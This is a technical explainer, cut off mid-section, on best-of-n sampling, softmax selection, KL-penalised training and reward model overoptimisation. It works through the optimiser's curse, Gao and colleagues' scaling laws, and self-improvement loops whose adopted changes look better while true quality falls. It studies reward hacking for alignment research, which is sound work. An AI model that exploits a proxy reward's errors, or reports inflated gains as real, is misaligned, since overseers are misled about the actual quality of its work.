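# Choosing from noisy reward scores: best-of-n, softmax selection and reward model overoptimisation

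## The choice rules and how they are related

Best-of-n sampling improves a language model's answers without training the model further. The model answers the same question n times, a second model scores each answer, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) note in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the method is simple, popular and competitive with far more elaborate ones.

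Best-of-n picks the answer with the highest score, but each score is only a noisy estimate of quality. This favours answers whose scores happen to be too high, so the chosen answer tends to be worse than its score suggests. This effect is known as the optimiser's curse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls it the winner's curse, its name in auctions. With enough candidates, real quality can even fall while the scores keep rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calls this overoptimisation.

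Some researchers would therefore sometimes choose the second-best answer. Others would keep the system closer to what the original model was likely to write, or would use pessimism, which means lowering an answer's score, or the weight on it, wherever the score is uncertain. The selection rules behind these proposals are more closely related than they look.

### What the score is

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer y, and researchers call this distribution a policy. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model that supplies the candidate answers, before any selection or further training. A reward model is another network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) built theirs by adding a new final layer with a single output to a language model that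 could already summarise Reddit posts.

The training data are comparisons. A labeller sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, which the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) counts among the simplest and most common forms of human feedback. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects the picks to the scores r̂:

P(y beats y′) = σ(r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

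If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' actual picks as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r̂(x, preferred) − r̂(x, rejected)). This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, shifted their scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

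The output r̂ is the proxy reward. People want the true reward r, the actual quality of the answer, and the two differ for several reasons. Labellers disagree, and those who produced the training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The network also learns from a limited number of comparisons (about 65,000 in the data that Stiennon and colleagues released) over a fairly narrow range of texts, and it picks up biases. The larger reward model that Stiennon and colleagues trained, for example, was biased towards length. When labellers improved a summary with small edits that made it shorter, the model preferred the improved version 63% of the time, while human evaluators did so 76% of the time.

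Measuring the true reward takes many human labels, which are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers and treated its score as the true reward in their experiments.

### Four rules on one prompt

Suppose someone asks why the sea is salty. The system draws n = 4 answers, A to D, and the reward model scores them 2.0, 1.6, 1.0 and 0.2.

Best-of-n draws n answers independently from π_ref, scores each one, and returns the highest scorer. Here that is A, every time.

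Soft best-of-n, which *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced, keeps the drawing and the scoring and turns the last step into a lottery. Candidate i wins with probability

exp(β r̂_i) / Σ_j exp(β r̂_j).

This is the softmax function, and β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the choice favours higher scores. At β = 1 the four exponentials are 7.39, 4.95, 2.72 and 1.22. They add up to 16.28, so A is chosen with probability 7.39/16.28, or 45%.

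| Answer | Score | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 25% | 45.4% | 87.6% | 100% |
| B | 1.6 | 25% | 30.4% | 11.8% | 0% |
| C | 1.0 | 25% | 16.7% | 0.6% | 0% |
| D | 0.2 | 25% | 7.5% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Expected score | | 1.20 | 1.58 | 1.95 | 2.00 |

In softmax selection, the odds between two candidates depend only on β times the gap in their scores. A scores 0.4 higher than B, so at β = 1 the rule is e^0.4 ≈ 1.5 times as likely to choose A as B. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the same odds that a labeller prefers A to B. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, so a value of β can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the scores. Theorists often fix the scale by converting each score to its percentile among the reference policy's answers, as do Khalaf and colleagues, and Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026)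 in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*. The scale doesn't affect best-of-n, which uses only the ranking.

The tilted policy involves no handful of candidates at all. It takes every answer the model could possibly write and reweights its probability:

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(β r̂(x, y)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(β r̂(x, y)) over all answers. For a language model nobody can sample from this directly. Even to choose the next token (a word or piece of a word), as Khalaf and colleagues point out, one would have to sum over every possible continuation of the text.

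Training with a KL penalty changes the model itself. The model in training, π, starts as a copy of π_ref. It writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and the algorithm subtracts a penalty that depends on how much more probable π makes this answer than π_ref did. An update then makes well-rewarded answers more likely, and the loop runs again on other prompts. The full reward in Stiennon and colleagues' version is

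r̂(x, y) − (1/β) · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

(They write β for the weight on the penalty, as do Beirami and colleagues, so their β is the reciprocal of an inverse temperature.) Training takes a lot of compute, but afterwards each question needs only one draw, whereas best-of-n needs n draws and n scores for every question.

### What each rule maximises

Average the log-ratio in that penalty over the answers π writes, and the result is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

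KL(π‖π_ref) = E_{y∼π} log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. A policy that discards the worse half of π_ref's answers and doubles the probability of the rest has a KL divergence of log 2, about 0.69 (all logarithms are natural). Researchers use the KL divergence to measure how far optimisation has gone. Beirami and colleagues also recommend keeping it small because a policy near the reference policy largely keeps the reference policy's abilities.

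So KL-penalised training tries to maximise E_π[r̂] − KL(π‖π_ref)/β. To find the best possible π, rearrange the definition of the tilted policy into r̂ = (1/β)(log[π_β/π_ref] + log Z) and substitute. The π_ref terms cancel, which leaves

E_π[r̂] − KL(π‖π_ref)/β = (1/β) · (log Z − KL(π‖π_β)).

Z does not depend on π, and the remaining KL term is non-negative and is zero only at π = π_β, so the tilted policy is the unique optimum. Training uses gradient steps to try to reach this optimum, and how close it gets depends on the network and the optimiser.

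The same algebra works on the n candidates alone, with entropy in place of the KL term. The entropy of a choice with probabilities p_i is H(p) = −Σ p_i log p_i. It is zero for a certain choice and reaches its highest value, log n, for a uniform one. Aminian and colleagues derive soft best-of-n this way: among all ways of choosing from the n candidates, the softmax uniquely maximises

Σ p_i r̂_i + H(p)/β.

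The sea-water example shows this. At β = 1, the softmax achieves 1.58 + 1.21 = 2.79, a uniform draw achieves 1.20 + 1.39 = 2.59, and always picking A achieves 2.00 + 0 = 2.00. At β = 5, the entropy has a fifth of the weight, and always picking A still achieves 2.00, which is within 0.03 of the softmax.

### Entropy bonus and KL penalty

Over the whole space of answers, an entropy bonus and a KL penalty do very different things. An entropy bonus pulls towards the uniform distribution, in which every string of text is as likely as every other. A KL penalty pulls towards π_ref. Take a model that can give only three answers to some prompt, and set β = 1:

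| Answer | Probability under π_ref | Score | With entropy bonus | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 90% | 1.0 | 10.0% | 80.2% |
| Less usual | 9% | 1.5 | 16.4% | 13.2% |
| Odd | 1% | 3.0 | 73.6% | 6.6% |

With the entropy bonus, the odd answer dominates because the objective doesn't account for how rarely the starting model writes it. Its high score raises its probability only from 1% to 6.6% under the KL penalty. Since −KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π) + E_π[log π_ref(y|x)], the KL penalty combines an entropy bonus with a preference for answers that are probable under the starting model, π_ref. Stiennon and colleagues gave both parts as reasons for using the penalty. The entropy bonus keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and the preference keeps its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on.

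Soft best-of-n has only an entropy bonus in its objective, yet it does not choose odd answers too often, because its candidates are drawn from π_ref. Of 100 answers drawn from this model, roughly 90 will be the usual one, 9 the less usual one and 1 the odd one. The entropy bonus favours a uniform choice among these draws, which is equivalent to a single draw from π_ref. If the counts are exactly 90, 9 and 1, the softmax over the 100 draws gives the three answers probabilities of 80.2%, 13.2% and 6.6%, the same as the tilted policy. The KL divergence of a choice p from the uniform choice over n draws is log n − H(p), so maximising entropy over those draws is the same as minimising this KL divergence.

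The equivalence depends on how the candidates are sampled. If an engineer removed duplicate answers before the softmax, or took the candidates from another model, the pull would be towards the distribution that the altered pool represented.

A small n also limits how often soft best-of-n can choose a rare answer. The odd answer appears in only 3.9% of sets of four draws, so no value of β can raise soft best-of-4's probability of choosing it to the tilted policy's 6.6%.

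### Limits that connect the rules

Soft best-of-n has two parameters, n and β, and the other rules are its limiting cases. As β goes to infinity with n fixed, the softmax puts all the probability on the highest-scoring candidate, which is best-of-n. As β goes to zero, it picks a candidate at random, which amounts to one draw from π_ref; n = 1 gives the same result at any β. As n goes to infinity with β fixed, the proportions of answers among the candidates approach their expected values, and soft best-of-n converges to the tilted policy at a known rate. The tilted policy returns to π_ref as β goes to zero, and as β grows it concentrates on the highest-scoring answers that π_ref can produce, assuming the scores have a maximum. Best-of-n concentrates on the same answers as n grows, so the order in which n and β go to infinity does not matter.

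Best-of-n therefore has no β to set. Instead, n determines its sharpness, which can be calculated exactly.

### How far best-of-n moves from the reference policy

An answer's percentile u is the share of π_ref's answers that score lower. If scores are continuous, so that there are no ties, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single draw from π_ref. The winner of n draws has a percentile below t only if all n draws do, which has probability t^n. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's percentile, n·u^(n−1). Best-of-n therefore multiplies the reference probability of each answer by n·u^(n−1). *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) compares this factor with the tilted policy's exp(β r̂)/Z. Both rules reweight π_ref by an increasing function of the score. If the tilt uses percentiles as scores, best-of-n behaves much like a tilt with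 β = n − 1 near the top of the range, where u^(n−1) is approximately e^(−(n−1)(1−u)).

The KL divergence is the average log of that multiplier under the winner's own density:

KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log(n·u^(n−1)) du = log n + (n − 1) · ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log u du.

The last integral equals −1/n, so KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

A second measure of distance, coverage, is the average of the ratio π/π_ref under π, without the logarithm. It equals one plus the chi-squared divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) for the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n, so the coverage is n²/(2n − 1).

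| n | KL divergence | Coverage | Winner's average percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 2.3 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 8.3 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 32.3 | 98.5% |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 512.3 | 99.9% |

Increasing the number of candidates in best-of-n from 64 to 1,024 takes sixteen times as much computation and adds less than 3 to the KL divergence. Soft best-of-n has a lower divergence. For scores between 0 and 1, Aminian and colleagues prove that its KL divergence is at most log[n/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−β))], which is 0.90 for n = 16 and β = 1, about half the divergence of best-of-16.

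For years papers treated log n − (n − 1)/n as exact for language models, but Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most return the better answer every time, which gives a KL divergence of log 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The gap comes from repeated answers. If no single answer has probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so it is nearly exact for long free-form text, where the same answer almost never comes up twice. For multiple-choice questions or one-number answers, it can be far too high. Consistent with this, Mroueh proved that the formula is exact when scores are continuous and no two answers share a score, and that it remains an upper bound under weaker conditions.

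Coverage grows roughly as n/2, while the KL divergence grows as log n, because coverage averages the probability ratio between the policy and π_ref and KL averages the logarithm of that ratio. If a policy makes an answer a thousand times more likely than π_ref did, that answer contributes 1,000 to the coverage average and only 6.9 to the KL average, each weighted by the answer's probability under the policy. A KL penalty is therefore much weaker than a coverage penalty on answers that the reference policy almost never writes.

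## Why the highest noisy score misleads, and when it is still the right choice

All of these rules choose by r̂, and r̂ contains errors. Petroleum engineers first described the problem with picking the highest of several uncertain estimates, long before language models existed. An oil company bidding for drilling rights has to estimate the value of a tract without knowing how much oil lies under it. Some companies estimate too high and others too low, and the company with the highest estimate usually bids the most. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell of Atlantic Richfield argued that companies therefore tend to win the tracts they have overvalued and lose the ones they have undervalued, even if their estimates are right on average. *On Competitive Bidding* supported this claim with a mathematical model and showed that it holds far more generally. Thaler (1988) describes a classroom version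 in which a teacher auctions a jar of coins. The average bid falls well below the value of the coins, but the winning bid exceeds it.

A decision maker with no rivals has the same problem. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, imagine three projects that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates each project's value with an independent, normally distributed error (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and picks the project with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, so the analyst will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With thirty such projects, the average disappointment would be about 2.

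Each of the three estimates is unbiased on its own, meaning that the errors average zero for a project of a given true value. But the analyst knows only the estimates, and the highest one is more likely to be too high than too low.

The disappointment shrinks when the projects really differ, though more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to that paper, fixed an error in their simulation and gave new figures for three projects whose true values lie a distance Δ apart:

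| Δ | Chance of picking the best project | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

At Δ = 1 the analyst picks the best project almost three times out of four, yet the chosen project's true value falls short of its estimate by half a standard deviation on average. The statistician Andrew Gelman concludes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the optimiser isn't making bad decisions, but that it is a mistake to take the winner's estimate at face value.

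### Sixteen answers with Gaussian noise

Suppose the true rewards of π_ref's answers to some prompt follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward model adds independent normal noise, also with variance 1. The scores then have variance 2. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the best-of-16 winner scores 1.77 × √2 = 2.50 on average.

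To find what that answer is worth, note that true reward and noise contribute equally to the spread of the scores. On average, half of any score comes from true reward and half from noise, so E[r | r̂] = r̂/2, and the winner is worth 1.25. More generally, if true rewards have variance τ² and noise has variance σ²,

E[r | r̂] = r̂ · τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls every estimate towards the average (here zero). The pull is stronger when the noise is larger. The quantity E[r | r̂] is the posterior mean, the expected true reward given the score.

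| n | Winner's score | Winner's true reward | Best true reward among the n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 2.34 |
| 1,024 | 4.59 | 2.30 | 3.25 |

The overstatement grows with n, but so does the winner's expected true reward, so there is no overoptimisation here. This holds even with more noise. If the noise had variance 9, the winner of best-of-16 would have a score of 5.59 and a true reward of 0.56, on average. That is a small gain for sixteen draws, but it is still better than one draw, and 64 draws would be better again.

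Choosing the second-best answer doesn't help either. The runner-up among 16 has an average score of 1.82 and an average true reward of 0.91. Its score overstates its true reward by 0.91, compared with 1.25 for the winner, but the user gets a worse answer. Halving the winner's score removes the average overstatement entirely without changing which answer is chosen.

### The best that any rule can do with the scores

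The same conclusion holds well beyond the Gaussian case. Take any rule that returns candidate i with probability p_i, where these probabilities may depend on the scores in any way at all but on nothing else about the answers. Given the scores, the expected true reward of the returned answer is

Σ p_i × E[r | r̂_i].

(This assumes that the candidates' true rewards and errors are independent of one another. If they aren't, the same argument works with candidate i's expected true reward given all the scores in place of E[r | r̂_i].) The sum is a weighted average, and a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. So no rule, random or otherwise, does better than returning the candidate with the largest E[r | r̂_i].

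If E[r | r̂] rises with the score, the highest-scoring candidate also has the largest posterior mean. Best-of-n is then optimal, and softmax selection loses value whenever it returns a worse candidate. The four sea-water answers scored 2.0, 1.6, 1.0 and 0.2. If those scores came from the Gaussian case above, the answers have expected rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. Best-of-4 then yields an expected reward of 1.0, compared with 0.60 for a random pick. Softmax selection yields 0.79 at β = 1 and 0.97 at β = 5.

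The requirement that the posterior mean rise with the score is fairly mild. It holds for any distribution of true rewards, as long as the noise is independent of the true reward and has a log-concave density. Log-concave densities include the normal but exclude those with heavy tails.

Heavy tails can break it. Keep true rewards at variance 1, but let the reward model make ordinary errors (standard deviation 1) on 99% of answers and wild errors (standard deviation 10) on the other 1%. A score of 2 almost certainly contains an ordinary error. A score of 8 almost certainly contains a wild one and so reveals almost nothing about quality. Bayes' rule gives:

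| Score | Chance that the error is a wild one | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 7% | 1.87 |
| 5 | 39% | 1.53 |
| 6 | 91% | 0.34 |
| 8 | 99.99% | 0.08 |

Given two candidates that score 4 and 6, best-of-2 returns the second, whose expected true reward is 0.34. Softmax selection at β = 1 returns the first 12% of the time, which raises the expected reward to 0.52. A deterministic rule that converts each score into its posterior mean and picks the highest returns the first candidate, for an expected reward of 1.87. The inequality guarantees that whenever softmax selection beats the hard maximum on raw scores, the hard maximum on corrected scores does at least as well as softmax.

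Using the guarantee requires knowing the posterior mean. If nobody can estimate it, the theorem establishes only that a better deterministic rule exists.

### Answers with unequal noise

Reward models are not equally reliable on all answers, and then the highest score can be the wrong choice even with perfectly Gaussian errors. Keep the prior at N(0, 1), meaning that true rewards have mean 0 and variance 1. Answer A scores 2.0 with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. Answer B scores 2.5 with a noise standard deviation of 2. The posterior means are

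A: 2.0 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6, and B: 2.5 × 1/(1 + 4) = 0.5.

B has the higher score and is worth less than a third as much.

| Rule | Chance of returning A | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hard maximum of the raw scores | 0% | 0.50 |
| Softmax of the raw scores, β = 1 | 38% | 0.92 |
| Fair coin toss | 50% | 1.05 |
| Softmax of the corrected scores, β = 1 | 75% | 1.33 |
| Hard maximum of the corrected scores | 100% | 1.60 |

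The softmax nearly doubles the yield of the hard maximum, but the coin toss, which doesn't use the scores, does better still. The raw scores rank the two answers in the wrong order, so any β above zero makes the worse answer the more likely choice. The softmax beats the hard maximum only because it favours the worse answer less strongly.

Smith and Winkler recommend the method in the last row of the table, which assigns a prior distribution to the true values, combines it with each estimate by Bayes' rule, and ranks the options by posterior mean. If the prior and the noise levels are right, this also removes the disappointment, because the winner's corrected score is its expected true value. The correction lowers the estimates without changing their ranking when they are all equally noisy, but it can change which option wins when some are noisier than others.

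A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on the rationality forum LessWrong, gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One box is labelled 50, which is exact. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels contain large errors, each the difference between two random numbers of up to 20. They read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The box labelled 60 ranks first only because of random error, and choosing it yields five fewer coins than choosing the box labelled 50. Choosing the second-highest label, 56, would be no better, because that box also holds 45.

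Denrell and Liu made a general version of this point in a 2012 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. If reliability varies enough between options, the top score will predictably be an unreliable one and choosing it will be a mistake. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cited the paper in discussing charity evaluation.

In the example of A and B, the raw ranking is correct as long as B's noise has a standard deviation below 0.75, but this threshold varies from case to case. To correct the scores, an engineer therefore needs to know roughly how noisy each one is. Practical methods differ mainly in how they estimate this noise.

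### Softmax selection as extra noise

Adding random noise to each candidate's score and returning the candidate with the highest total can select each candidate with exactly its softmax probability. This result, known as the Gumbel-max identity, holds when the noise added to candidate i's score is g_i/β, where g_i = −log(−log U_i) and each U_i is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each g_i then follows the standard Gumbel distribution.

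The proof takes a few lines. Candidate i wins if g_j < g_i + β(r̂_i − r̂_j) for every other candidate j. A Gumbel draw falls below any number g with probability exp(−e^(−g)). Write t = e^(−g_i), which has density e^(−t). Given t, candidate j falls short with probability exp(−t · e^(β(r̂_j − r̂_i))). Multiply these probabilities together, include the density of t as the term for j = i, and integrate:

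P(i wins) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t · Σ_j e^(β(r̂_j − r̂_i))) dt = 1 / Σ_j e^(β(r̂_j − r̂_i)).

Multiplying top and bottom by e^(β r̂_i) gives the softmax formula.

So soft best-of-n is best-of-n with fresh noise added to the scores. This noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28/β, which at β = 1 is larger than the reward model's own noise in the Gaussian case. Because the added noise is unrelated to answer quality, it can only make the ranking worse when the scores already rank the candidates correctly. It helped in the example of A and B because the scores ranked them wrongly and the noise sometimes reversed the order.

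In the Gaussian case, soft best-of-n approaches the tilted policy as the number of candidates grows. This policy has an average score of 2β and an average true reward of β. At β = 1, even an unlimited supply of candidates yields an average true reward of only 1.0, which best-of-8 also achieves. The tilted policy's scores overstate the quality of its answers by 1.0 on average, compared with 1.25 for best-of-16, but its answers are worse.

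### What randomising can still buy

All of this relies on the posterior mean E[r | r̂_i], which requires a probability distribution over the errors. A designer who has no idea what the errors look like can't compute that mean, and may prefer to protect against the worst case.

Suppose that exactly one of the scores of the two best sea-water answers, 2.0 and 1.6, is too high by 1. Always returning the first answer could yield only 1.0. A fair coin toss yields 1.3 on average whichever score is wrong, and softmax at β = 1 guarantees an average of at least 1.24, so randomising improves the worst case. But if the designer thinks the two scores are equally likely to be wrong, the first answer has an expected value of 1.5, which is 0.2 more than the coin toss. Whether to randomise therefore depends on whether the errors occur by chance or as if chosen by an opponent who knows the rule and picks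 the most damaging error.

*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a post from an AI alignment training programme, applies worst-case reasoning to a system that chooses among policies. It builds on the quantiliser, which ranks options by proxy reward and draws at random from the top fraction q of a trusted base distribution. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the average loss from errors grows by at most that factor. If the designer knows only a limit on the proxy's average error under the base distribution, the optimal policy is always a quantiliser. A reader pointed out in the comments that KL-penalised training is also optimal in the worst case, for a different set of possible errors, and that almost any way of restraining a policy is optimal for some such set. Such an optimality proof is therefore weak evidence for a rule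 unless the errors the rule guards against resemble the ones reward models make.

Randomness can also make a policy easier to evaluate. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) studies rules that assign treatments to people using past data. An analyst can check a new rule by reweighting the outcomes of people whose past treatment matches what the new rule would have given them. If the new rule departs sharply from past practice, few people match, and the estimate becomes too noisy to show whether the new rule is better. Bastani and colleagues therefore look for the best compromise between expected benefit and the chance of demonstrating a statistically significant improvement. This compromise gives a reason to randomise that maximising expected benefit alone does not. The resulting policies are random, and they stay close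 to past practice for people whose outcomes vary a lot.

### The maximum as an estimate in Q-learning

Softening a maximum can make sense when the maximum is used to estimate value rather than to choose an answer. The best-known case is Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves that estimate towards the reward it received plus the discounted maximum of Q over the actions available in the next state. The maximum of noisy estimates is too high on average, an error called maximisation bias, and the error spreads because each state's estimate is used to update those of the states before it.

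Gelman's post describes a decision tree with the same structure. The decision maker picks the better-looking option at each branch, then averages over the branches to value the whole tree, and the resulting estimate is too high.

Here the overstatement can also cause bad choices. Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 1, or move to a state with ten actions whose true values are all zero. If the ten estimates have independent errors with standard deviation 1, their maximum averages 1.54. An agent that values the state by this maximum will usually give up the certain reward for a state worth nothing. The harm comes from comparing an inflated estimate with an accurate one, since the ten actions are equally good and choosing any of them loses nothing.

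Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, separates the two jobs. It keeps two sets of estimates learned from different experience, uses one to select the next state's best action and takes that action's value from the other. Luck in the first set no longer inflates the value. In the example, the average estimate drops from 1.54 to 0. G-learning, which Fox, Pakman and Tishby published in 2016, keeps one set of estimates and replaces the maximum with a soft version,

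(1/β) · log Σ_a ρ(a) · exp(β Q(s, a)),

where ρ is a fixed prior policy. At small β this is close to a plain average, and at large β it approaches the maximum. The algorithm starts with a small β, while the estimates are poor, and raises it as they improve. With ten equally weighted actions and β = 1, the soft value in the example averages at most 0.5. It is less inflated, so the agent is more likely to take the certain reward.

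Keeping selection and evaluation separate removes the inflation due to random noise, but not the inflation due to errors that both sets of estimates share. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a world where no assignment could improve employment over chance. The standard procedure, which uses a predictive model to judge the assignments, still estimated gains of around 60%, within the 22–75% range reported in published studies of the real problem. The paper also shows in theory that training separate models on separate data for choosing and judging doesn't necessarily help, because both models can overrate the same assignments, which the optimiser then tends to select. A second reward model trained on similar comparisons could fail as a check on best-of-n for the same reason.

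### Loops that keep whatever scores better

Many recent AI systems improve themselves by having a language model propose changes to its own instructions, tools or code. The system scores each version on a small set of test questions, and the best one replaces the current version if it scores higher. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, analyse this selection step as a choice among noisy scores. When noise and true differences have equal variance, their formula for how far the winner's score overstates its gain gives the same 2.50 and 1.25 as the Gaussian example.

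A loop faces one comparison that best-of-n doesn't, between the winner and leaving things as they are. Suppose proposed changes have an average true effect μ, with spread s, and the measured gain has independent noise with standard deviation e. The posterior mean of a change is positive only if its measured gain exceeds

−μ · e²/s².

If changes are harmful on average, μ is negative and the threshold for adopting a change is above zero. For example, with an average effect of −2 percentage points, a spread of 4 and noise of 8 (sixteen questions gave noise of roughly 4 to 11 points in the experiments), the system should adopt a change only if its measured gain is at least 8 points. A greedy loop adopts any change with a measured gain above zero. Hu and Tang prove that in the extreme case, where all proposals are equally harmful and the loop draws new questions each round, the system gets steadily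 worse while every adopted change looks like an improvement. It gets worse faster with more proposals per round. Here the overstatement does lower true quality, because the loop compares a lucky score with zero.

The proposals in their experiments were mostly harmful. Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters wrote four new versions of their own instructions per round, for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school mathematics problems. The researchers also scored versions on 600 questions that the loop never used. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4–39% of rewrites improved on the version they would replace. When the loop used 16 questions to select a winner, the winner's real lead over its round's average was 1–51% of its measured lead.

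Hu and Tang then ran a pre-registered study of whole loops. After selection on 16 questions, the final version's score exceeded its accuracy on unused questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Larger question sets also led to better instructions for question classification, where the smaller model's real gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points. Larger sets made no detectable difference in mathematics, where no version of the loop gained much.

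The corrected acceptance rules did not beat greedy acceptance. One rule chose the change with the largest posterior mean and accepted it only if that mean was positive, with μ and s estimated from a pilot run. Loops that used this rule with 16 questions ended 2.1 points below greedy ones on average, a difference just short of statistical significance. Another rule selected a winner on half of the questions and accepted it only if it won again on the other half. Those loops ended 1.6 points lower, a difference chance could easily explain. A conventional significance test at the 5% level did far worse on question classification, losing 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger.

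The loops broke an assumption of the posterior-mean formula, which applies to a single decision on new questions. In that setting, the calibrated thresholds did improve results. The loops instead reused the same questions every round. A version that won partly by luck keeps its lucky score on those questions, and the next challenger must beat that score, so greedy acceptance may already impose a hidden threshold. Hu and Tang call this lock-in and found patterns consistent with it, though they did not isolate it as the cause. A pilot estimate can also be poor, and the posterior-mean rule did worst in mathematics, where its prior came from a single run.

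The real gain was easier to measure than to improve. Scoring the first and latest versions on 64 unused questions took about a tenth as many evaluations as the loop. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still about as large as the gains these loops usually make.

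## How true reward rises and falls as optimisation increases

Independent, normally distributed errors can't make the true reward of best-of-n fall, but in experiments it often does fall. Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements in 2022. Their gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues' work on human feedback. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer with the higher gold score. They then trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score as optimisation increased.

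### Two fitted laws

The gold score typically rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of KL(π‖π_ref). Two short formulas fit the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

(Gao and colleagues write α and β for a and b. The values differ between the two methods and from proxy to proxy.)

For best-of-n, a is the initial slope of the gold score against d, and b determines how quickly that slope falls. The derivative, a − 2bd, is zero at d = a/(2b), where the gain peaks at a²/(4b). Halving b doubles both the peak gain and the value of d at which it occurs. The gain returns to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

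With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, best-of-16 gains 0.90, and the gain peaks at 1.00 when n = 147. It then falls to 0.95 at n = 1,024 and 0.66 at n = 60,000, and reaches zero only at about 24 million candidates. The decline is slow because the KL divergence of best-of-n grows only as log n.

The formula for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it probably doesn't hold near the start of training.

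Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted gold scores up to n = 60,000.

As proxies grew, b fell smoothly with the logarithm of their size. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many distinct comparisons improved a proxy substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller policy because it started from a higher gold score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

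Reinforcement learning moved much further from the reference policy than best-of-n did for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much two different methods have optimised. The two methods look much more alike when true reward is plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

These smooth curves are averages over many prompts. For a single prompt, the gold score changes erratically as n increases. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes, which had a higher proxy score than "A sponge" (0.90 against 0.23) but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

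The gold model and the proxies were all built on GPT-3, so they may share errors that people would notice. The experiments also do not measure any difference between the gold model's preferences and what people want.

### How preference data limit the peak

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one for its effect on peak true reward.

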